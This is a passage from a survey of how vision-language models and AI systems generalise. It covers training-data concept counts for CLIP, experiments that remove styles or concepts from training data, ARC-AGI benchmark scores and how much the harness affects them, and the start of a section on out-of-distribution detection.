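In *VL-Taboo*, Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues (2022) searched LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web pictures meant to resemble CLIP's private training data. They counted the captions that contained class names from three benchmarks: ImageNet, CUB (which covers 200 bird species) and a newer version of Animals with Attributes. Most ImageNet class names appeared between 100 and 100,000 times. A photograph of a zebra with the word "zebra" in its caption works much like a labelled example, so these classes were not zero-shot in the older sense.

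OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, tended to be more accurate on classes whose names appeared in more captions, but counting names has limits. "Crane" appeared in 103,000 captions, but the model recognised none of the test pictures of that class, probably because the word can mean a bird or a machine. The model recognised 70% of the pictures of the "European gallinule", although that name appeared in only 18 captions. The bird is also called a purple swamphen, and the search would have missed captions that used that name instead.

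Vogel and colleagues then withheld the class names, as in attribute-based zero-shot learning. Instead of "a photo of a zebra", the prompt was "a photo of an animal" followed by a list of attributes.

| OpenCLIP's prompt | 50 animals | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 90.3% | 61.0% |
| Class name and attributes | 92.0% | 59.0% |
| Attributes only | 46.8% | 7.1% |
| Guessing | 2% | 0.5% |

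The rows with attributes use 19 attributes per animal and 7 per bird. Perfect knowledge of each picture's attributes would have given 99.9% accuracy on the animals and 91.3% on the birds, so the lists contained enough information. In another test, the model had to choose between the right name with wrong attributes and a wrong name with the right attributes. It chose the right name at least 94% of the time.

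The model can therefore classify by description to some extent, but it depends mostly on names that appeared in its training data. The size of the gap between its accuracy with names and with descriptions is uncertain. The researchers used the model itself to pick which attributes applied to each animal picture, which made that test easier. The bird test may have been harder because phrases such as "has head pattern crested" are unlike most web captions.

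### How accuracy grows with frequency

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) carried out a much larger search in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted how often each appeared in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million pictures. They then compared the counts with the performance of ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators.

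They counted a picture only if its caption contained the concept's name and an image-tagging program found the concept in the picture. This excludes, for example, a photograph of a car park with a caption that mentions a zebra. In LAION-400M, the picture and caption shared no concept in about 5% of pairs. In a set of 15 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, they shared none in 36% of pairs.

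Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of matching training pictures, and b is the gain from having ten times as many. The table gives average accuracy for concepts in each range of counts.

| Training set and model | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pictures, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
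| 12 million pictures, ViT-B/16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

In the second row, accuracy rises by about 11 points between the last two columns. A concept with 500 pictures would need about 4,500 more for a gain of that size, and a further 45,000 for another equal gain. Most concepts have far fewer pictures than that, since over two-thirds were almost absent relative to the size of the training sets.

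The trend might have arisen because common concepts are also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues examined a model trained without the 50 million pictures, out of about 200 million, that were most similar to test images. Accuracy fell overall, but it still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. It also did so for a model trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions.

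The evidence is weaker for image generators. The main result uses an automatic score for how attractive the images look, and human ratings followed the trend less consistently. In a small additional study, six people judged whether generated portraits of 360 public figures were accurate, and their judgments followed the trend.

### What a count of zero means

The column for zero is the closest to a test of true zero-shot learning. With the small training sets, accuracy was much lower for concepts with no matches than for those with a few. With LAION-400M, accuracy was about the same for both groups, and the largest model correctly classified 60.4% of pictures of concepts for which the search had found no matches.

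One explanation is that the search missed them. Udandarao and colleagues set the image tagger to avoid false matches, even though this meant overlooking real ones, and they left zero-count concepts out of their main analysis for this reason. The red-necked grebe, a widespread water bird, has a count of zero, but 400 million web pictures probably include at least one correctly captioned photograph of it.

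The other explanation is that a large model can work out an unfamiliar class from familiar parts. A model that has learned what grebes look like and what "red-necked" means could identify a red-necked grebe without having seen one. Udandarao and colleagues searched for each concept separately and did not study combinations, so their counts can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The claim in their title is therefore stronger than their evidence, which shows that more examples help and that the gains shrink, but not that a model can't recognise a class that was missing from its training data.

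Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. In these tests they are often particular bird species or aircraft models, which are hard to tell apart with any amount of data. Removing similar pictures does not fix this. A stronger test would vary the number of pictures of one concept and retrain the model each time.

### Which part of CLIP's training made it robust

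Researchers search training data for concepts to check whether a model's test classes were new to it. CLIP's high scores on sketches and other renditions raise the same question about styles, and researchers have mostly studied it by retraining models with parts of the data removed.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the amount of training data, the kind of data, language in training, language in the prompts, and the loss that matches pictures with captions. Earlier work had made the amount of data an unlikely cause by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves the model on the same trend line.

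To isolate the effect of language, they found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one set of models on these captions and another on the ordinary class labels, using the same pictures. Both sets of models fell on roughly the same line and were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

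They also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They took a network trained on 15 million Flickr pictures without using their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of those pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. Their program found these names by simple text matching and discarded the rest of each caption.

| Training on the same Flickr collection | ImageNet | Average of shifted test sets |
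|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Neither the prompts, tested in more than a hundred variations, nor other losses of the same general type explained CLIP's advantage. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers use a wide variety of web pictures without paying people to label them.

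Most of these models were much less accurate than OpenAI's, so the experiments can't rule out that language helps only at a larger scale. They also don't show whether the data helped because its photographs were varied or because it included sketches.

### Removing near-copies of the test pictures

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M contains near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified about 69% of the sketches with near-copies in LAION-400M, compared with 35% of those with nothing similar there.

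They then removed the close matches and retrained CLIP. To decide what counted as close, they used ImageNet as the standard:

1. Remove duplicates from LAION-400M, which leaves about 200 million pictures, and add ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test sketch, find the most similar picture in ImageNet, using the distance between CLIP's image embeddings.
3. Delete every LAION picture that is more similar to the sketch than that.

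For example, suppose the ImageNet picture most similar to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6. A LAION sketch of a dog with a similarity of 0.8 would be removed, and a LAION sketch of a teapot with a similarity of 0.4 would stay unless it was too similar to another test sketch. After this step, no image left in LAION is more similar to a test sketch than the most similar ImageNet picture is.

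After the procedure deleted 8.3 million images, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. Effective robustness, the gap between actual and expected accuracy, therefore fell from roughly 36 points to 31, so near-copies explain only a small part of that gap.

Many sketches of other subjects remained in the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted this and did not claim to have tested CLIP on an entirely new style. They doubted that anyone could define "sketch" precisely enough for such a test, since it is unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug should count.

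### Removing a whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers attempted the test (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They divided pictures mainly by texture, labelling photographs with fine detail "natural", drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures "renditions", and anything mixed or doubtful "ambiguous". They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, trained classifiers on most of them, and used the classifiers to sort the 200 million.

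The researchers set a strict threshold, so that about 98% of the pictures a classifier accepted for a category belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions, and they set the rest aside. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained pictures of the wrong kind. Then they trained the same version of CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures.

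| Training set | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. Putting renditions back restored the accuracy (second row), which shows that the missing style caused the loss, rather than a general fault in the filtered data. The relative loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, which gives some reason to expect it at larger sizes too.

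The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because the experiments removed different things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the earlier, pruned dataset and found that at least 6.4% of it, or about 12 million pictures, were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% of the full dataset. Pruning had removed the drawings most like the test drawings, but a model could still learn what drawings look like from the ones that remained.

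Accuracy of 17.8% is still well above chance, so models learn something from natural pictures that carries over to drawings. Models trained on more natural pictures also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. However, part of the 17.8% may come from leakage. If 2% of the natural set was misclassified, it contained more than a million pictures of other kinds.

The experiment also leaves part of CLIP's robustness unexplained. The model trained only on natural pictures was as robust as one trained on ordinary LAION data on test sets of natural photographs, including ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. The model may have generalised to new positions, or the web photographs may already have included objects in such positions. None of these studies removed unusual positions from the training data, and it would be hard to define them well enough to do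 so.

### Familiar classes in partly familiar styles

A model may have trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats but no sketches of dogs. To recognise a sketch of a dog, it must combine a familiar class with a familiar style, which researchers call compositional generalisation. In domain generalisation, the model must handle a style that is absent from its training data.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on data in which they controlled the number of styles and which classes appeared in each. Training on a variety of styles was essential for both domain and compositional generalisation. Training on some classes in the test style did not always help with the others, and with a poorly chosen subset, models could do worse on the missing classes than models trained on no images in that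 style. One possible reason is a bias also found in generalised zero-shot learning, where a model trained on sketches of only cats and cars learns to label any sketch "cat" or "car".

Kempf and colleagues also examined the networks' internal features. A network generalised successfully when it processed different styles similarly from its middle layers onwards. If it processed sketches and photographs separately until the end, what it had learned about dogs in photographs helped little with sketches.

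### Leaving one concept out of the paired data

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, removed classes instead of styles. Many models that answer questions about pictures consist of an image network and a language model, which developers train separately and then connect with an adapter. The adapter is trained on pictures paired with text, and it turns image features into a form that the language model can use. Gideoni and colleagues tested what happens when both parts have learned a concept but the pairs don't include it.

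The image networks had trained on ImageNet's labels, so they could already recognise a zebra. The language model could answer questions such as "What is a zebra?" The researchers then deleted every pair whose text named the concept or whose picture CLIP rated similar to "a photo of a zebra". This removed at most 9% of the data. They tested each concept on about 100 new pictures.

The researchers ran the experiment in three forms. In the retrieval test, a small model chose among 1,000 class names for each picture. In the captioning test, a small model had to mention the concept in its description. The third test used the same task with LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. The small models had five concepts held out: zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. The LLaVA-1.5 test added ten more, and the researchers trained three models for it, each with five concepts held out.

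| Test | Concept left out of the pairs | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 210 million parameters | 3.8% (0.2–9.2) | 81.0% (47.3–99.4) |
| Captioning, 210 million parameters | 1.2% (0.0–3.0) | 84.0% (57.9–98.6) |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% (11.9–32.8) | 87.3% (80.0–94.1) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. They are wide for the small models trained on full data because there were only five concepts, but they do not overlap the intervals for the models trained with concepts left out.

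The large model's mistakes suggest that some visual information reached it even when it did not give the right name. It described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe" and a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. More complex adapters did not help the small captioning model, which named the missing concepts 2.0% of the time with one and 2.2% with another.

Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between how image and language models arrange concepts. The simplest adapter is a linear map T, which has to send the image vector v of each concept to the matching language vector w. Suppose the image network places the zebra exactly at the sum of two other concepts:

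v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes)

If training has taught the adapter to handle horses and stripes correctly, linearity fixes its output for a zebra:

T v(zebra) = w(horse) + w(stripes)

This is the right answer only if the language model's own vectors are related in the same way. Suppose the model places "horse" at (1, 0) and "stripes" at (0, 1), so the adapter's output for a zebra is (1, 1). If "zebra" is at (0, 2) and "giraffe" is at (1, 0.5), the output is much closer to "giraffe". The adapter could have learned to correct this if the training data had included zebra pairs.

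To see whether such relations match in practice, they collected pictures for 15,455 analogies of the form "king is to queen as man is to woman". The correct fourth concept was among the ten nearest candidates more than 75% of the time in language models, but less than 45% of the time in image models. Many of the analogies involve countries, cities or abstract words, which pictures represent poorly, so the mismatch may be smaller for objects such as zebras. The argument also assumes exact relations, while those in real models are approximate. It offers a plausible cause for the failure but doesn't establish how large the failure should be.

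The 7-billion-parameter model may have scored higher because scale reduces the problem, or because it guessed from context, for instance by listing a toothbrush whenever it described a bathroom. To test for guessing, Gideoni and colleagues asked it to name only the main object in a few words, and it still named the missing concept 19.6% of the time.

Another possibility is that the filters missed some relevant pairs. An early version removed "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and the 20 or so pairs that remained were enough to make the model name toothbrushes much more often. When the researchers made the picture filter stricter, accuracy on the missing concepts fell by about half. They suspect that some relevant pairs also remain in the main experiment, in which case 21.5% overstates how well the model performs without any.

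Gideoni and colleagues also caution that, although leaving a concept out of the pairs produced the failure their theory predicted, they have not shown that bringing the two parts into closer agreement would remove it. They also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image networks, and closer agreement correlated with better scores on four tests known to be hard for such models.

The result applies most directly to models whose image network was trained without language. LLaVA normally uses CLIP's image encoder, which has already learned from captions to associate zebras with the word "zebra". Gideoni and colleagues replaced that encoder so that the concept would be new to the connection between the image encoder and the language model. A developer who uses CLIP's encoder avoids the failure for any concept in CLIP's captions, but may still face it for concepts that are also missing from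 those captions.

The toothbrush accident also suggests, for few-shot learning, that a small number of paired examples can have a large effect when both parts of a model have already learned the concept. By contrast, Udandarao and colleagues' trend implies that further gains on a common concept require tens of thousands of pictures. The two results concern different stages, since CLIP has to learn what the object looks like, while LLaVA's adapter only has to connect what the model's two parts have already learned.

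### Models whose training data are secret

Outsiders can't use either method on models with private training data, including OpenAI's original CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Experiments on LAION show what happens to models built in the same way, but not how many sketches OpenAI's data contained.

Public datasets can serve as a rough substitute. Udandarao and colleagues found that the frequencies of concepts in four public datasets had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 with one another, despite large differences in size and filtering. A concept that is rare in all of them is therefore probably rare in private web data too. They chose 290 such concepts, collected about 130,000 test pictures, and called the result *Let It Wag!*

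| Model | Training data | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Private | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| Google's SO400M model | Private | 83.4% | 67.3% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | 46.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | Filtered public data | 83.4% | 71.9% |

Models trained on private data were less accurate on the rare concepts, as were those trained on public data. This is consistent with private data having the same gaps, but the rare concepts may also be harder to tell apart. The drop in accuracy was generally smaller for more capable models. These scores date from 2024.

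This approach also works only for data that resemble the public web. The public counts would not include specialised pictures that a developer bought, artificial ones it generated or examples of rare concepts it added. Using recent photographs does not solve the problem either. The *Let It Wag!* pictures date from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training sets, but a grebe in a new photograph is still a familiar kind of bird if the training data contained older photographs of grebes.

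To help settle how much of a zero-shot test was new to their model, developers could run these searches themselves and publish the counts without releasing the data.

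## Tests made of newly invented tasks

Testers who can't search a model's training data can invent tasks and keep them hidden. A model can't have memorised the answer to a puzzle that nobody has published, though its developers may have trained it on puzzles of the same kind.

An early approach was to change the rules of a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other language models to add numbers in base nine, where 35 + 48 is 84 instead of 83. They made similar changes to chess and programming. The models solved some of the altered problems but did much worse than on the usual versions, which suggests that they partly relied on procedures specific to the usual rules. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret, because its developer could easily have generated millions of base-nine sums to train it on.

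### Grid puzzles with a hidden rule

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In versions 1 and 2, each puzzle has a few example pairs of coloured grids, plus a test grid. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to the test grid. Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a puzzle has two to six example pairs and that no two puzzles share a rule. Each puzzle is therefore a few-shot task, with the example pairs as its support set.

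Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than a real one. The letters stand for red, blue and green cells, and the dots stand for empty cells.

```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     R . .         . . B         R . .
          . . .         . R .         B . G
          . . .         . . .         . . .

Output    . . .         . . .         ? ? ?
          . . .         . . .         ? ? ?
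          R . .         . R B         ? ? ?
```

After the first example, the rule could be to flip the grid upside down or to let coloured cells fall to the bottom. The second example rules out flipping, which would leave the red cell in the middle row. In the test grid, red is above blue in the same column, a case that neither example covers. If the cells behave like solid blocks, blue lands on the bottom row and red rests on top of it. But a rule that moves every cell to the bottom row, where one would overwrite the other, also fits both examples.

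To choose between these rules, a solver needs a prior belief that objects don't vanish or pass through each other. ARC-AGI limits its puzzles to priors of this kind, called core knowledge. They include basic geometry, counting and the idea that objects persist, but not language or cultural symbols.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle. Most puzzles in version 2, released in March 2025, combine two or more rules. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), version 2 has 1,000 training puzzles, 120 public test puzzles and 240 hidden ones. A solver gets two attempts at each test grid and must get every cell right. In the competition, the solver runs for at most 12 hours on four graphics processors, without internet access.

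### Games with no stated rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. An agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, which shapes matter or how to win. It has to gather its own examples by acting and observing the results.

There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are "semi-private", for testing commercial models on their developers' servers, and the other half are for the competition. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only those that at least two of them solved completely. It also designed the hidden games to be out-of-distribution relative to the public ones, with limited overlap in how they work.

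The score for each level compares the number of actions the agent took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median among people who finished the level. If it is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 earns 25%, and one that needs 100 earns 1%. Scores slightly above 100% are possible on a level, but not for a whole game. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. An agent that finished the first three levels with twice as many actions as people would earn

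(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 × 25% = 10%

A system can therefore have some success and still score low. To score near 100%, it must finish the games and work out their rules about as quickly as a person.

### The record of scores

On the grid puzzles, the best scores in the yearly competitions rose each time designers and researchers found a better method.

| Competition | Test | Winning score on hidden puzzles |
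|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

NVIDIA reports that its winning 2025 entry used a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 and that three other teams also passed 85%. Better open models probably account for part of the rise in scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system ran a model with 176 billion parameters on the permitted hardware by removing parts of the network and storing much of the rest at three bits per weight.

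Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to near the maximum in about six months. The scores below are for the semi-private games. The two columns differ in the harness, which is the software that passes observations to the model and controls what it can remember.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | — |
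| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report the July figure in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* and give 0.51% for March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September figures and adds that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Faisal reports the December figures.

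The foundation acknowledges a small risk that semi-private games will leak, because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer. The competition avoids this risk because its solvers run offline on games kept from developers. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, so high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't depend on leaked games.

### How much the harness changes a score

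OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score because the model had already solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the two causes OpenAI found. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

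OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

Memory has such a large effect because an agent learns from its own past moves and their results, as a few-shot learner learns from the pictures in its support set. If pressing a key moved a blue square on turn 3 and the record of that turn is deleted, the agent must press the key again to find out what it does, and each repeated test lowers its score.

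GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the model scored 96.7% with the harness that preserved its reasoning, even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". It reached only 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard harness. A model that reasons little has little reasoning to preserve, so a fuller record of earlier moves may explain much of the gain. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

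The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it choose what notes to carry forward, so scores also depend on how well a model takes notes. The other harness is closer to how a developer would set up its own model. Constantin notes that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. When both models used the standard harness, Astra's score was still eight times as high as Sol's.

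Other harnesses contain far more help. The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old messages summarised | 38.3% |
| NOOA, an agent system from NVIDIA | 85.1% |
| Schema, Zeng and colleagues' system | 95.35% |

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports the NOOA result. Zeng and colleagues reported their own score. Their method reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average. The designers of both systems could also study the public games in advance. To show the danger of this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

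Strategies that people build into a harness may not work in other games. The foundation hired researchers to develop harnesses on three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% in another game. This concern applies less to GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%, because its harness preserved memory without supplying a strategy, and the games were hidden.

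### How solvers adapt to a new task

One method is test-time training, in which the solver changes its weights after it receives the new puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer that starts from random weights:

1. Write each pair of grids as a sequence, with the input cells followed by the output cells.
2. Train the network to predict these sequences, using both the training puzzles and the example pairs of the test puzzles. The answers to the test grids stay hidden.
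3. Give each puzzle its own list of learned numbers, which lets the network treat different puzzles differently while sharing what they have in common.
4. Give the network a test grid, along with its puzzle's list of numbers, and have it generate the output.

This took 1.5 hours on one graphics processor and solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Like the fine-tuning in MAML, the method trains on the support set, so its training data includes the new rule, but only a few examples of it.

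CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is solving, with no pretraining or outside data. ARC Prize reports that it scores about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. A network can therefore solve some puzzles using only their own examples and its built-in assumptions, but few of the harder ones.

Another method is to write a program that reproduces the examples. In the invented puzzle, a program that flips the grid fails on the second example, and one that drops the coloured cells reproduces both. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. With 100 operations there are a million three-step programs but a trillion six-step ones, so this kind of search works only for short rules. Case and Danger's more selective search, which uses no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles.

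Language models can propose likely programs instead of trying them all. The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization* describes a system that has GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, runs it, fixes any errors and combines the results of several attempts. Frieder's system has independent agents write and test programs, and then another agent reviews their answers. Testing catches programs that contradict the examples, but a program with the wrong rule can still fit them. In the invented puzzle, the program that lets red and blue overwrite each other would pass both examples.

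In the interactive games, agents can also choose which evidence to collect. Frieder's agent tests its ideas about the rules with short batches of moves. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that remain available when the conversation grows too long. For example, it might record that a key moves the blue square up, test whether the square can pass through a wall and add the result. The weights are not trained on the test games.

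NOOA's agent has to predict the result of each batch before submitting it, so an unexpected result reveals a mistake in its understanding. Schema turns the rules into a program, checks it against everything that has happened in the game and uses it to plan. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra doing something similar without a specialised harness. The model described games as compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

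More elaborate tools don't always help. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made its mid-2026 solver, which also wrote code, perform worse. The team credited the solver's gains to better models and the ability to process images.

### Two readings of the scores

One interpretation of these results is that models can now learn new tasks from very little evidence. The rules were hidden, the answers had to be exact, and GPT-6 Astra usually worked out the games in fewer moves than people did. The results are much stronger than those from experiments on synthetic functions, where transformers often failed on combinations of things they had learned separately.

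On the other reading, the tasks are new combinations of familiar elements, and the models have trained on many similar ones. The models could then succeed by interpolating, like the agent on the chessboard. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, and train on the correct solutions. Millions of such puzzles could cover the range of possible rules so densely that almost all the hidden test puzzles would be close to at least one of them.

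The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has happened with versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't name the test. The model had evidently learned the format in training. This doesn't show how many similar puzzles it had practised on, because it could have learned the format from the public puzzles and discussions of them, which are widely available online.

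*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests the effect of practice more directly. It gave systems 200 versions of 25 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, then tested them on new versions of those puzzles and on 100 unseen puzzles. It penalised systems for wrong answers and for each example they requested. The table shows how much of that penalty the small model Qwen3.5-9B avoided compared with the same set-up without the earlier experience.

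| What the system kept | New versions of the 25 puzzles | Unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| A tested program for each puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Updated weights | 57% | 29% |

The 3% saving is too small to distinguish from zero. A stored program captures one rule, so it is of little use for another. Training the weights made the model better at puzzles of this kind in general, which supports the second reading. But Qwen learned by imitating a stronger model, so it may have picked up general problem-solving habits or become better at using the harness. The experiment can't separate these gains from those due to familiarity with the puzzles.

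The two readings predict different results for tests that go beyond new combinations.

| Change to the test | If models learn new tasks from little evidence | If practice on similar tasks explains the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Present the same rules in an unfamiliar format | Scores fall slightly | Scores fall sharply |
| Build simple tasks around an element absent from training | Models need only a few examples | Models fail even though the tasks are simple |
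| Release a new kind of test | Existing models do well at once | Scores start low and rise once developers can train on similar tasks |

The history of ARC-AGI partly fits the last prediction of the second reading. Models had made rapid progress on version 2 when version 3 appeared, yet the best scored only 0.50% on the new version, and scores then rose steeply within months. However, version 3 also required exploration and memory, and OpenAI's experiment showed that the official harness lowered its model's score, so the low early scores were partly due to models failing to retain evidence.

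The hidden games in version 3 are stronger evidence for the first reading than the grid puzzles are, because the designers deliberately made them different from the public games. They also rejected games that were too similar to one another, using a test based on whether one short program could solve both. But they couldn't compare the games with a company's private training data. If OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on thousands of invented games, some of those could have been similar to the hidden games, even though the public had never seen the hidden ones.

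The scores rule out the simplest form of memorisation, retrieving a stored answer. They support the claim that models can infer an unfamiliar rule when its elements are familiar, whether that ability came from broad training or from training on puzzles. They are much weaker evidence about how models handle unfamiliar kinds of input, such as infrared photographs, because every grid has clean cells in a fixed set of colours.

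According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Testing models released before the benchmark's first examples become public would help distinguish between the two readings, especially if the harness preserves everything the models learn during a task.

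## Tests of whether a model can recognise unfamiliar inputs

Inputs to an AI system in use don't come labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors try to identify inputs that don't resemble the model's training data. A detector can warn that the model's answer may be unreliable, so that the system can do something safer than act on it, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

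### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold t:

accept x if s(x) ≥ t, otherwise flag it

Here a high score means that the input looks familiar. Raising t catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones.

Suppose four familiar pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If each familiar picture is paired with each unfamiliar one, the familiar picture scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC (called AUC earlier) is 92%, where chance would give 50%. The other common measure, FPR95, sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then counts the unfamiliar ones it also accepts. With only four familiar pictures, the detector has to accept them all, so the threshold t is 0.4. It then also accepts one of the three unfamiliar pictures,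 the one that scores 0.6, so FPR95 is 33%.

Papers define FPR95 in opposite ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measures the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake, which is 25% in this example. The OOD results below use the first definition, as does *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026).

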